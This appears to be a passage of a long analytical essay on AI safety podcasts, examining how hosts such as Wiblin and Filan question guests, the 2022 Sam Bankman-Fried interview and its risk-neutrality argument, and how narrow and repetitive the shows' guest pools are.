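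Some of Scarfe's challenges were also weak. When he argued that nobody can specify a four-month task in advance, Barnes called the claim "obviously too strong" and gave the example of making a program run faster by a set amount. Scarfe has commercial ties too, since the episode's sponsor, Prolific, supplies human feedback to AI developers.

The comparison isn't a controlled test, because Scarfe had two guests and spoke months later, when the public argument about the chart had given him more to ask about. Still, the two interviews complement each other, since Filan examined how METR made the measurement and Scarfe questioned what other people were concluding from it.

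Scarfe, a sceptical host, also took a specific claim to question from an insider interview. Barnes had candidly told Wiblin, a friendly host, on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that AI might be able to improve itself within as little as two years. Scarfe was surprised and asked what steps would lead to that. Barnes put the chance of it happening that year at a low single-digit percentage, then described how AI might create better training exercises and use computing power more efficiently.

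### Wiblin's rule: object once

Wiblin deliberately limits how much he pushes back on guests. In the conversation that 80,000 Hours released in 2022, he says that when he argues against a guest's claim, the guest very often just repeats it. So he objects once, lets the guest reply and leaves the audience to decide. He would rather spend the time finding out what else the guest thinks.

He recognises that listeners may take his silence for agreement. But if he ended by saying he still disagreed, he would feel obliged to let the guest respond, and they would go round in a circle. He prefers to leave his opinion ambiguous, and hopes regular listeners will learn what he tends to believe. He does sometimes talk about his opinions directly. In the introduction to his 2023 interview with Leike about the superalignment plan, he told listeners that his comments were his own guesses, feelings and opinions,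 and not the considered view of the whole 80,000 Hours team.

This works poorly for someone who hears only one episode, because they don't know what Wiblin usually believes and can't tell whether he has been persuaded or is being polite. His interview with Sam Bankman-Fried later became the most serious example.

Filan's interviews suggest that a host often needs to object more than once. If he had stopped after his first objection about human ratings, Pope would have finished by claiming that deception requires a more complicated rule, and would never have granted that the worry was correct. Leike would have finished by answering a question Filan hadn't asked. Filan made progress in both cases by changing what he said. He showed Pope that the argument from simplicity could support the opposite conclusion, and he asked Leike a shorter, plainer question.

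Wiblin is right that contradicting a guest again is a waste of time. A second objection is worthwhile when the guest has misunderstood the first or answered only part of it. The host has to notice this during the conversation, and Filan's technical training helps with that. Listeners also need patience. Filan and Pope needed several turns to establish what they disagreed about, and many of Wiblin's listeners might have preferred a new topic.

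Wiblin gives a more personal reason for avoiding longer disagreements. In the 80,000 Hours conversation, he says the show had never held a debate, either between him and a guest or between two guests. He was a little scared of the format, and thought there was "a degree of cowardice on my part". He found it awkward to disagree with someone in front of a large audience and didn't know how hard to push, but thought he should probably get better at it. Bergman encouraged him to try, and mentioned that Julia Galef had held productive debates on her podcast, Rationally Speaking.

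Wiblin says directly that hosts avoid uncomfortable exchanges, which is better evidence for the critics than most of what they offer themselves. They usually have to infer this avoidance from friendships and funding. But the reason he gives is ordinary embarrassment, not fear for his job or his funding, and an outsider might feel it too.

### Shows built for disagreement

Disagreement is less awkward on shows where everyone expects it. On Doom Debates, Liron Shapira, who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, argues with guests who often think it won't. Listeners are unlikely to mistake his position. But because he shares the AI safety community's central fear, his guests may have to defend their doubts more often than the community has to defend its beliefs. The Critiques of EA podcast, by contrast, is about objections to effective altruism.

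A debate can also make people less frank. Leike told Filan that he didn't know what a full solution to alignment would look like. If an opponent could have used that admission against him, he might have talked about his team's progress instead.

A host can also get premises discussed without holding a debate by inviting guests who reject them, as Trazzi did with Emil Wallner on The Inside View. Such an interview is bound to touch on whether the danger is real, even if every question is gentle.

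For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a series FAR.AI published in 2024, an insider interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts about the same main subjects, including the mistakes their community had made. The mistakes they named included being too insular, relying too much on theoretical arguments and supporting the leading AI companies. Outside critics of the community make similar complaints.

As in San Benito, the questions were fixed, so the interviewer didn't have to decide what was too awkward to ask, and no guest had reason to feel singled out. Fixed questions also make the answers easier to compare. The complaint that the community is insular is much harder to dismiss as a personal grievance if ten out of 17 people make it in reply to the same question than if one podcast guest does.

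A guest who is asked about the community's mistakes can criticise the group without naming anyone in it. For example, a researcher can say that the community helped AI companies too much without saying whether her own employer did. Guests would find it harder to evade a question about what their own organisation has got wrong, and a host who asked every guest that question could do so without seeming hostile.

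Filan already leaves room for this kind of answer by ending with an open question. He asked Rein whether there was anything he should have asked but hadn't. Rein wondered how long METR's measurements would remain useful for judging risk, since once AI systems can clearly do AI research, knowing that they have become even more capable may not show how dangerous they are.

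## The Sam Bankman-Fried interview: when the host's disagreement went unsaid

The best-documented failure of a friendly interview on these shows is Wiblin's interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, who then headed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's richest donors. Wiblin made a claim that he says he didn't believe, Bankman-Fried agreed with it, and Wiblin never objected. The interview was mainly about philanthropy, not AI.

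Wiblin and Harris (2022) recorded the interview in February 2022 and released it on 14 April as *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and all the staff of Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, the FTX Future Fund, resigned, according to the revised show notes from 80,000 Hours (2022). Prosecutors had charged him by mid-December. He was later sentenced to 25 years in prison, according to the host's introduction to the podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*.

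### Interviewing a success story

Wiblin had known Bankman-Fried for years. As a physics student at MIT, Bankman-Fried had lunch with Will MacAskill, who told him about effective altruism. He then discussed his career with MacAskill and Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, who suggested several paths, including "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. He chose that one, and by 2022 he was worth tens of billions of dollars. 80,000 Hours was therefore interviewing one of its donors, whose success seemed to prove its advice right.

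Wiblin is clearly warm toward Bankman-Fried in the transcript that 80,000 Hours published. He mentioned that some people doubted Bankman-Fried would give his fortune away, and asked what might persuade them. Bankman-Fried suggested checking again in a year. Wiblin then vouched for him, saying that his guest had no interest in fast cars or yachts. At the beginning and end of the episode, Wiblin told listeners where to apply for Future Fund money.

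Wiblin did challenge Bankman-Fried on some subjects. He doubted that cryptocurrency had many productive uses, and argued that ordinary investors do better if they buy a diversified fund and leave it alone. When Bankman-Fried proposed putting social media messages on a blockchain, Wiblin worried that anyone who obtained a user's private key could read that user's messages forever. He also suggested that a donor as dominant as Bankman-Fried should pay people to explain what he was getting wrong. Wiblin was much gentler when he asked about Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk and the way he ran his companies.

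### The case for gambling with a billion dollars

About six minutes into the interview, Wiblin asked why Bankman-Fried had taken such a high-risk approach to doing good. Bankman-Fried's answer relied on expected value, the average across a gamble's possible outcomes. He thought a donor could spend at least $100 billion before risking running out of good things to fund, and should therefore aim for enormous successes and accept a high chance of failure.

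Wiblin told listeners that a person who is already rich gains little from a second fortune, but that doing good doesn't have diminishing returns like that, at least on the scale of what one person can earn. "So you kind of want to just be risk neutral," he concluded. A risk-neutral donor would accept any gamble that raises the expected value, however likely the gamble is to fail.

The host gave the example of betting $10 billion on an even chance of ending up with $20 billion or nothing. He called this madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

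The example was poor even for a risk-neutral donor, because a 50% chance of $20 billion has an expected value of $10 billion, which he already had. If he staked everything on the same bet ten times in a row, his expected wealth would still be $10 billion, but he would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left. Wiblin noticed part of the problem as he spoke and added that it might be an even bet.

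The page that introduced the episode used a better gamble: a 10% chance of having $15 billion to donate, instead of a certain $1 billion. The gamble's expected value is $1.5 billion, so the page recommended it and called this high-risk approach to philanthropy "totally rational".

That conclusion depends on how much good the last dollar does compared with the first. If the value of a cause's funding grows with the natural logarithm of all the money in it, every doubling of the total does the same amount of good, whether it takes $1 billion or $20 billion. For a cause that already has $10 billion, the certain gift would then add ln(11/10), or about 0.095. The gamble would add, on average, a tenth of ln(25/10), or about 0.092, so the certain gift would be slightly better.

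| Money already in the cause | Gain from $1 billion for certain | Expected gain from a 10% chance of $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $3.75 billion | 0.236 | 0.161 |
| $10 billion | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| $15 billion | 0.065 | 0.069 |
| $20 billion | 0.049 | 0.056 |

The answer depends on whether the cause has more or less than about $11.5 billion. If it has less, a win would bring in so much money at once that the last few billion would achieve relatively little. The page's recommendation could therefore be right for a well-funded cause but wrong for a neglected one, and Bankman-Fried said he cared most about neglected causes.

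The illustration also leaves out several dangers that Wiblin raised later. Organisations may have hired staff because they expected the donor's money. Other donors may lose their fortunes in the same recession. And the venture meant to earn the money may do serious harm, so that losing the bet leaves the world worse off than never making it.

### What Wiblin says he believed

After FTX collapsed, the journalist Matthew Yglesias criticised the paragraphs on the episode page for presenting a mistake in reasoning as sound effective altruist doctrine. In a clarification on the EA Forum, Wiblin entirely agreed with Yglesias that very large donations have diminishing returns. He said he would lean towards the certain $1 billion, but would choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million because neither sum would make much difference to a field's total funding.

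He thought $15 billion would more than double the resources of the causes Bankman-Fried cared about, and perhaps increase them as much as fivefold. Doubling implies existing funding of $15 billion, and a fivefold increase implies $3.75 billion, so in the illustration above the gamble is worth taking at only one end of his range. One commenter thought altruists probably should gamble, and Wiblin accepted that the case for it was plausible. He was much firmer about the general principle, and wrote that being risk neutral about dollars would be "severely misguided".

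A pseudonymous commenter asked whether Wiblin had held these views when the episode came out or had adopted them since. Wiblin replied that he had held them for as long as he could recall. He pointed out that 80,000 Hours tells people to work on neglected problems, which makes sense only if extra money does less good in a field that already has plenty.

The interview contains some evidence for this. Wiblin told Bankman-Fried that he'd had mixed feelings when he first heard about the crypto trading firm, because Open Philanthropy was already struggling to give away its billions as fast as it wanted. He had wondered whether Bankman-Fried should help spend the existing money instead of trying to earn more. This was a good objection, based on diminishing returns. But because Bankman-Fried had since become rich, Wiblin introduced it as a mistake, said he felt like a bit of an idiot for having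 thought it, and asked what he had got wrong.

Wiblin gave several reasons for leaving his doubts out of the discussion of risk. Many listeners had never heard of expected value, so he wanted to explain the basic case first. He estimated that more than 99.9% of them would never control billions of dollars, and thought most of them should worry less about failure. The few who did control that much money would have advisers to warn them. By "totally rational", he had meant thinking in terms of expected value in general, not trying to maximise dollars.

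He also said that he or Harris wrote the text for each episode's page, and that colleagues rarely checked its substance. He thought these were probably the only pages on the 80,000 Hours site without such checks, whereas staff debated the organisation's articles at length. Podcast feeds limited descriptions to 4,000 characters, and he expected listeners to get any missing nuance from the interview itself.

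"Overall I think I screwed up a bunch about this episode," Wiblin wrote. He apologised for the times when the show garbled ideas and told readers that if something on it sounded wrong, it might well be wrong. In the clarification, he particularly regretted not asking about how risky projects can do more harm than good.

### The commenter's objections

The pseudonymous commenter appreciated the reply but found the appeal to simplicity hard to accept. They argued that if Wiblin could publish something he considered severely misguided because it was simpler, readers might wonder what else on the site its staff didn't believe. Wiblin answered that episodes and their pages had never set out the staff's considered positions, with the possible exception of Todd's episodes on the organisation's key ideas. He said the show often interviewed people he partly disagreed with, and that readers shouldn't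 think much less of the written articles because of this mistake.

That answer works for opinions the guest expresses. In the same interview, Bankman-Fried argued for improving society's institutions in general over concentrating on a few specific dangers. Wiblin says he disagreed but let him make the case, and listeners could tell the opinion was Bankman-Fried's. But Wiblin said the line about risk neutrality in his own voice, so listeners couldn't tell whose opinion it was.

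The commenter also noticed that Wiblin excused the page's lack of subtlety by pointing to the interview, which also lacked subtlety on this question. Another reader quoted the passage about gambling $10 billion, and Wiblin agreed that it was "not our finest moment". He said people speaking unscripted often focus on one point and miss others. He also said he should have compared the gamble with keeping $5 billion, but couldn't think of the right number in time.

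This is a fair defence of the recording, but a weaker one of the page, which Wiblin wrote afterwards. He argued that making the show as polished as the articles would more than halve its output. The commenter asked for much less, such as a caveat in the transcript or a link to 80,000 Hours' existing article on how much risk to take. A sentence saying that Wiblin disagreed when the sums were this large would have used perhaps 100 of the 4,000 characters.

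The commenter also argued that ordinary listeners who take big risks can hurt themselves and their families, even if they never control a billion dollars. Outsiders, the commenter added, were likely to read whatever 80,000 Hours published as the movement's opinion, because 50.7% of respondents to the 2020 survey of effective altruists considered it important in getting them involved. The commenter took Wiblin at his word about what he had believed, but thought that someone who had only the episode and its page could conclude, without being uncharitable, that he had endorsed the argument.

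Wiblin usually relies on listeners to judge a disagreement for themselves, but here his own went unsaid, so they had little to judge. He couldn't recall anyone criticising the passage before the crash. One listener wrote afterwards that Bankman-Fried's risk neutrality had briefly seemed senseless at the time, but that they hadn't mentioned it to anyone or thought through what would follow if he meant it.

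### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours reacted quickly to the collapse. In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), it said it would remove passages that presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example but keep some mentions for transparency. On 17 November it put a note above the interview transcript saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example. By 30 November it had removed its links to the Future Fund. Wiblin recorded a new introduction to the episode on 1 December, and the show notes now link to his clarification and to the original page.

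80,000 Hours gives a longer account on its *Our mistakes* page, last updated in early 2023. The organisation says it deeply regrets featuring Bankman-Fried so prominently and regrets "some elements" of how it handled the podcast episode. It also says it has updated its vetting procedures for stories like the one it published about his career.

In May 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) listed the changes to its advice. Its article on earning to give now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example. 80,000 Hours also told readers that they should generally limit possible harm before pursuing large gains, gave more advice on avoiding accidental harm, and toned down its language about doing the "most" good. It had also started vetting the case studies on its site more carefully.

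These changes address the bad advice about risk, but not how the show conducts interviews. Neither the list nor the mistakes page includes a rule that a colleague must check the text accompanying each episode, or that a host should tell listeners when he is explaining an argument he rejects. Wiblin had written only that they would see whether the light checking continued. He hoped he would be more likely to notice the problem next time, which relies on the same person to catch it.

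### What tougher questions could have exposed

The argument about risk was the easiest to test. Wiblin could have asked how much money Bankman-Fried's favourite causes already had, and whether the fifteenth billion would do as much good as the first. Bankman-Fried had thought about this, since he estimated that at least roughly $100 billion could be spent usefully. A follow-up might have shown that the two men disagreed mainly about how quickly returns diminish, and listeners would have learned that the question was open.

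On the more practical matter of bankruptcy, Wiblin did ask how likely Bankman-Fried was to end up giving away less than $1 billion because "things really fall apart". Bankman-Fried put the chance below 10%, but wouldn't say it was below 1%. Wiblin remarked that the odds weren't so high and the upside was large if FTX kept growing, then asked about grants.

Wiblin had another opportunity two hours later, when he recalled that the trading firm had often risked going bust in its early days. Bankman-Fried agreed and said many things had been "balanced on a knife's edge". Wiblin followed up on a different part of the answer, about how success depends on several skills at once. After the collapse, a commenter on Wiblin's clarification suggested he might have asked whether, if Bankman-Fried still favoured bets like these, people should expect to hear that FTX had gone bankrupt. Even a vague answer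 would have helped a listener who was about to leave a job for a project that depended on Future Fund money.

Wiblin also knew that several people had become disillusioned with the trading firm early on and left, which an outsider might not have known to ask about. He asked how Bankman-Fried had coped personally, and mentioned how hard such episodes are for mental health and motivation. Bankman-Fried said it had been important to understand what had gone wrong, but Wiblin didn't ask what that was or why the staff had left. In March 2023, effective altruists were discussing a Time article whose headline said that the movement's leaders had received repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. Questions about the departures might have brought out some of those concerns.

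A follow-up question might also have corrected the picture of a frugal billionaire. Wiblin told listeners that Bankman-Fried slept on a beanbag at the office and lived with roommates. Bankman-Fried admitted he liked "nice apartments", but Wiblin didn't ask about Bankman-Fried's own. When critics later called this picture false, Wiblin said he had believed several media profiles and his guest hadn't contradicted him. He denied trying to mislead anyone and apologised for any false impression.

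Tougher questions probably wouldn't have exposed the fraud. A guest who is misusing his customers' money has a strong reason to lie about it, and a podcast host can't inspect an exchange's accounts. Members of the US Congress had questioned Bankman-Fried about cryptocurrency in December 2021, and he was pleased with how constructive the hearing was.

Hosts outside the movement admired him too. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an interview conducted that January for Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen called him perhaps the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away. But Cowen also challenged his ethics, asking why someone with his beliefs would fund research into longer lives when paying people to have more children might be cheaper. In May another podcast released *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants to Save the World* (2022), whose description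 presented his problem as how to spend billions of dollars to save humanity.

The bad argument and the fraud may still have been connected. Fortune (2022) reported three days after the bankruptcy that some people blamed his effective altruist mindset for FTX's troubles. In its 2023 list of changes, 80,000 Hours said his willingness to maximise expected value so naively had plausibly contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. But many people take large risks with their own money without stealing anyone else's, so getting him to defend his attitude to risk wouldn't have shown that he was dishonest.

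The most useful question might have been who would lose if one of Bankman-Fried's gambles failed. In Wiblin's example, a donor stakes his own $10 billion and at worst has nothing left to give. But an exchange also holds customers' deposits, and when FTX failed, its customers lost money on bets they had never agreed to make.

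## How narrow the guest pool is, and whether it matters

Critics suspect that most guests on these podcasts come from the same small community, which anyone can check because the shows publish their episode lists. Bankman-Fried, for example, had given money to 80,000 Hours and taken its career advice before its podcast interviewed him.

### Where recent guests worked

The table below covers 42 interviews. Six are AXRP episodes 45 to 50, from summer 2025 to August 2026. Another 13 are the new guest interviews that appeared in the 80,000 Hours Podcast feed between 13 January and 2 June 2026. The remaining 23 are consecutive interviews from the Future of Life Institute Podcast, from autumn 2025 to June 2026, as listed on the show's website and Castbox. AXRP's share is small because Filan publishes rarely.

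Each interview counts once, under the guest's main job at the time. The count leaves out essays by the hosts, readings, compilations and repeats. A safety non-profit is any independent organisation that works mainly on the effects of advanced AI. The definition is broad enough to include Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems might be conscious, and the Windfall Trust, which studies what AI could do to the economy. An outside critic is someone from outside the AI safety community who came on to argue against its main claims.

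| Guest's main job | AXRP | 80,000 Hours | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety non-profit | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| The show's own organisation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI company | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| University or public research institute | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Funder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside critic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 23 |

Several of these placements are debatable. Yoshua Bengio is counted as a university professor, although he also founded a safety non-profit. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto used to lead a team at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra is counted under METR but previously made grants at Coefficient Giving.

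In the "other" row, the 80,000 Hours guests are two Carnegie Endowment researchers who appeared together, a Russia specialist from the think tank RAND, and two experts on biological threats. The FLI guests are the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and three people who work on AI companions, family policy or child development.

Guests from non-profits in the field, including the shows' own organisations, gave 23 of the 42 interviews, or 55%. Guests from AI companies gave only four. Two of those guests, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, worked at Google DeepMind, and none worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. This fits Wiblin's view that people inside large organisations make difficult guests, but it also means listeners mostly heard about the leading companies from outside observers or former employees.

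Judging by the titles and descriptions, no guest in the 42 interviews came on to argue that losing control of AI is a far-fetched worry. This is the strongest support the count gives the critics, and it doesn't depend on how anyone classifies Bengio.

A guest's employer is only a rough guide to their views, though. On 80,000 Hours, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the only safe AI would have no values of its own and would defer to its operators. Two months later, Will MacAskill discussed how much ethical character an AI should have, and proposed making advanced systems very averse to risk and paying them for their work. Shah's episode advertised his disagreements with "doomers". Somebody who heard all three would learn that people in AI safety disagree about a great deal, but would hear much less about whether the whole concern is a mistake.

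FLI's guests come from more varied backgrounds than its large number of non-profit guests suggests. Michael Toscano wants AI policy to protect families, and the computer scientist Maya Ackerman argued that alignment can make machines less creative. But many of the outsiders support conclusions that the institute already campaigns for, such as limits on AI companions, so they add new reasons to worry about AI more than they add disagreement about whether to worry. For example, the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who appeared in October 2026, warns about emotional attachment to chatbots, though she doesn't work for an AI safety organization.

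### The same names and organisations

AXRP began with three of Filan's colleagues, but he soon ran out of colleagues to interview. Filan's episode list and the later Lifland interview add up to 59 interviews with 57 people. Only Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Beth Barnes and Caspar Oesterheld have appeared twice.

80,000 Hours relies more on repeat guests. A copy of its guest index that runs to July 2026 lists roughly 200 names. MacAskill has six episodes, and Ben Todd and Holden Karnofsky have five each. MacAskill and Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, and Karnofsky used to run its largest funder. So the guests who appear most often are also among those with the closest ties to the show.

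The AXRP and 80,000 Hours guest lists overlap less than one might expect. Thirteen of AXRP's 57 guests (23%) also appear in the 80,000 Hours index. Four of the 23 FLI interviews were with people who have been on at least one of the other two shows, and Duvenaud has been on all three.

The organisations repeat more than the people do. Forethought, which researches how society should prepare for very advanced AI, supplied guests for four of the 42 interviews, with at least one on every show: Tom Davidson on AXRP, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill on 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill again on FLI's podcast. Davidson's interview about AI-enabled coups and Hadshar's about extreme concentrations of power may well be independent warnings, but the two researchers are colleagues, and a listener who hears both should know that before counting them as two.

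The shows also interview people from one another's organisations. Todd discussed preparing for human-level AI on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in August 2025, and the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark has been a guest on 80,000 Hours. The institute's chief executive, Aguirre, has been on AXRP. None of this is improper. Todd knows a lot about careers, and a show about AI would have reason to invite him even without a shared connection to effective altruism. But each organisation gains a sympathetic platform for its ideas, and a host has some reason to treat a guest kindly if the guest's employer may later do the same for them.

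FLI has recently relied more on its own people. Of the five episodes it published between 22 October and 2 December 2026, three featured Tegmark, his fellow co-founder Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Aguirre, according to the show's feed. In those three, Gus Docker interviewed a founder or the chief executive of his own employer. The other guests were Turkle and Connor Leahy, who wants a legal ban on superintelligence.

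The METR connection is harder to judge because METR's staff page doesn't give Filan's start date. He may not have been considering a job there when he interviewed Rein in September 2025. The episode notes in Filan's *AXRP* feed link to METR's website and research but include nothing about a connection between host and guest. If there was no connection yet, there was nothing to disclose. Adding the date he joined to the notes would settle the question for anyone who finds the episode now.

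80,000 Hours handled a closer tie more openly in its October 2025 interview with Karnofsky, which it re-released in November 2026. The episode notes explain that he now works at Anthropic and that his wife is its president, which gives him a large financial stake and makes it impossible for people to see him as independent. Wiblin also spent more than four minutes of the interview on whether that stake biases Karnofsky, and nearly nine on whether anyone can trust Anthropic or any other AI company.

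### When one interview appears on two shows

Cross-posting makes the guest pool look larger than it is, because the same interview appears as an episode in two feeds. Nathan Labenz made two of the 23 Future of Life Institute (FLI) interviews for his own show, the Cognitive Revolution. One was with Gleave. The other was with Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, and FLI republished it on 6 February 2026.

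The institute labels its cross-posts clearly, so double-counting is mostly a risk for people who count appearances without reading the notes. Suppose a student collects ten episodes to find out how many researchers expect human-level AI within five years, and two of them are copies of others in the collection. If both guests whose interviews appear twice say yes, and so do two of the other six, the student will report six out of ten instead of four out of eight.

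Cross-posting can also bring in people whom the host wouldn't have interviewed. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours republished a conversation between Robert Wright, host of the NonZero podcast, and Jeremie Harris, head of Gladstone AI and co-author of a 2024 report on AI risk commissioned by the US State Department. Harris criticised Coefficient Giving at some length, claiming that it had discouraged outsiders from briefing officials in Washington for fear that the government would respond by racing to build superintelligence. He also described grantees who told their funders what they wanted to hear.

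The notes to that episode disclose that Coefficient Giving, the organisation Harris was attacking, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. They add that not everyone will remember the history as he does, and that he credits the organisation with understanding the problem better than almost anyone. Critics expect an insider show to avoid this kind of complaint. Wiblin recommended the conversation to his listeners, but it was Wright who asked the questions.

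Harris said he had thought "we ought to be dead by now". He is outside the funders' circle, but he shares its central fear and holds it more strongly than many insiders.

### From the world's problems to AI

Keiran Harris once hoped that there would never be a year in which 80% of the 80,000 Hours Podcast's episodes were about AI. In November 2025, Michelle Hutchinson wrote in *Changes to the 80k podcast* that around 80% of episodes would be about AI for the foreseeable future. She explained that the whole organisation now saw the arrival of transformative AI as its best opportunity to improve the long-run future.

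The show has kept to that plan. Of the 13 new interviews in the first five months of 2026, ten (77%) were clearly about AI. Todd's was about careers but also covered AI at length, and counting it raises the share to 85%. The other two were James Smith's, on mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from reversed molecules that immune systems might not recognise), and Samuel Charap's, on a ceasefire in Ukraine.

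Much of the remaining variety came from older interviews. The show repeated ones about the abolition of slavery and the evolution of depression, and made a four-hour compilation of past guests talking about global health. Over the same months it released seven items without a guest, in which a host read an article or gave an analysis. All seven were at least partly about AI.

By November 2026 the feed covered other subjects even less. All eight items it carried between 5 and 24 November concerned AI. The only newly recorded interview by a host of the show was Tom Reed's conversation with Julian Gewirtz, who had worked on China at the US National Security Council. The rest were three essays by the hosts, an announcement, the Karnofsky repeat, the cross-post from NonZero and a recording of lectures by Paul Christiano. These three weeks may not be typical, because the period is short and the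 US midterm elections had just given the hosts plenty to talk about.

The show's description has also changed. In March 2026 a directory listing still advertised conversations about the world's most pressing problems. By late April its Apple Podcasts description advertised "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else".

### What listeners wanted instead

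Many of the replies to Hutchinson's announcement were complaints. The most popular, by Matt Lerner, scored more points from forum users than the announcement did. He said he now listened much less, partly because he already thought about AI all day at work, and had stopped sharing episodes with people outside effective altruism. He argued that someone willing to listen to three hours about vaccines might subscribe and learn about AI later, but that the show no longer gave that person an episode to start with.

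Another listener, who had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, had stopped recommending it since it turned to AI. A third, who worked in AI and cared about safety, found the AI episodes repetitive. Ozzie Gooen made a similar complaint about most non-technical discussion of AI, which he thought kept returning to the same questions without much progress.

The complaints came from long-standing fans on an effective altruism forum, the people most likely to have heard the arguments before. Hutchinson replied that most of the show's recent growth had come from YouTube, where new viewers may be hearing the arguments for the first time. The complaints are good evidence that the change annoyed loyal listeners, but we can't tell from them whether it reduced the show's influence overall.

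One commenter, writing as HillaryfromCanada, compared the AI episodes to a firehose and missed the show's other subjects. They later added that episodes on AI risk could win them back by including a wider range of people. They described the people discussing AI risk as dangerously homogeneous, mostly white men from rich Western countries with narrowly technical interests, and wanted to hear from other regions, faiths, occupations and stages of life. A count of employers can't test that complaint, but the November 2026 feed includes an example. Listeners heard about China from Luisa Rodriguez, in an essay, and from a former American official.

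Yarrow Bouchard asked for guests who doubt that today's methods will soon produce human-level AI. The suggestions included François Chollet, who designs reasoning tests for AI systems; Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of machine learning; and Jeff Hawkins of the company Numenta. Bouchard argued that such guests would be useful even to somebody 95% sure they were wrong, because answering them would reveal the hosts' assumptions. Hosts who talk only to people who agree with them also don't learn to persuade anyone else.

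Bouchard's example of a good sceptical episode featured an insider, the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped to found effective altruism. Ord had questioned the trends that many people in the movement relied on to predict AI progress. The hosts can therefore find some disagreement within their own circle if they look for guests who have changed their minds or never agreed.

Wiblin partly accepted the criticism. He had already begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive that year, and he agreed that it needed a wider range of both topics and guests. He wouldn't promise a return to the old mix, because he thought the current situation required a different strategy. Hutchinson said the show would still occasionally cover subjects such as development economics, but less often than before.

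Wiblin and his colleagues had recorded at least four of the 13 early 2026 interviews before Hutchinson posted her announcement, so the other nine are a better test of his intentions than the full set. Seven of those nine were clearly about AI, so the complaints had no visible effect on the share of episodes about AI. The topics were fairly varied, though, and included AI consciousness, nuclear deterrence, biological weapons and the future of democracy. The Carnegie researchers, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, argued that AI probably won't destroy nuclear deterrence, an unwelcome conclusion for anyone who wants to portray AI as all-powerful.

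The guest index up to July 2026 includes none of the sceptics Bouchard suggested and none of the critics Hendrix interviewed (Ahmed, Torres, Burrell and Metcalf). The index records only the people who came, so it doesn't show whether Wiblin invited any of them. Bouchard had warned that the best-known names might be hard to get.

Sceptical arguments do reach the show, but often in the host's words. In a February 2026 essay, Wiblin spent about 12 minutes explaining why many people had come to expect slower AI progress, then seven arguing that the "radical pessimists" were still wrong. In April he discussed three charges by critics of Anthropic and its supporters in their dispute with the Pentagon. He found all three arguments mediocre, though he thought one was interesting. His verdict may be fair, but no critic was in the studio to object if he had picked the weakest version of a charge.

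AXRP has a similar arrangement. The notes to Filan's interview with Eli Lifland list the research they discussed, including the blogger titotal's long critique of the *AI 2027* forecast and a reply to it. Lifland could answer the critique on air, while titotal's side depended on how well Filan presented it.

### The case for a narrow pool, and its limits

A show about specialist research has to interview specialists, and some specialities are tiny. Robert Long told Rodriguez that his organisation, Eleos AI, had three people. Smith said that fewer than ten people in the world worked full-time on the risks from mirror bacteria. A host who wants to know what such researchers have found may have only a handful of possible guests, most of whom will know one another.

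Some recent guests also come from well outside the usual circle. Filan (2026), in *48*, introduced Guive Assadi as chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to the leading AI developers. Many people in AI safety would object to that business. Assadi argued that if AI systems owned property, they would depend on the legal system that protected it, and so wouldn't want to kill or rob people. The conversation, about two hours long, covered British settlers in Tasmania, an example that counts against expecting a more powerful group to respect a weaker one's property.

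80,000 Hours says it invites people from "a wide range of career paths", including academics, activists, entrepreneurs and policymakers. Its index supports this, listing guests such as the security expert Bruce Schneier, the journalist Ezra Klein and the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang. The EA Forum's entry on the podcast, however, describes its guests as notable figures in or adjacent to effective altruism. Both descriptions are fair for the show's whole history, but the recent AI episodes draw guests from a narrower range.

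A host may also have a good reason to leave out some sceptics. AI systems improved so quickly in 2026 that a guest who had predicted an early halt to progress would have spent much of the interview explaining the mistake. But this reason applies only to sceptics who doubt what AI will be able to do. Someone can accept that AI will soon outperform people at most work and still doubt that it will try to seize power, or that the research these shows promote would stop it. Faster progress makes that guest more useful, because the disagreement is now about how dangerous capable AI will be rather than when it will arrive.

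In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, showed what a wider pool can add by interviewing 97 AI researchers. Most had published at one of two large machine-learning conferences, and few worked on safety. Gates asked when they expected very general AI and whether they found the standard arguments for danger convincing. Most thought such AI would arrive eventually, but they were divided over the arguments. Some doubters expected developers to solve alignment problems as part of their normal work, or to catch them in testing before releasing a system.

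Those are ordinary working assumptions, and listeners to a podcast that invites only safety researchers and famous sceptics may never hear anyone defend them. The interviews are old now, and the researchers' opinions about timing have probably changed a great deal. Gates was also concerned about AI risk, so an insider did these interviews too. Gates heard different views by interviewing different people, and any of the four podcast hosts could do the same.

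How much the narrow guest pool matters depends on what a listener wants from the show. Suppose that 60 out of 100 qualified researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, and a show interviews nine of them and one of the other 40. Its episodes could still explain very well why the 60 are worried. But a listener who took the ten guests as a representative sample would conclude that 90% of researchers hold that view, and tough questioning of the nine would not correct that error.

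## How far a published episode can serve as a historical record

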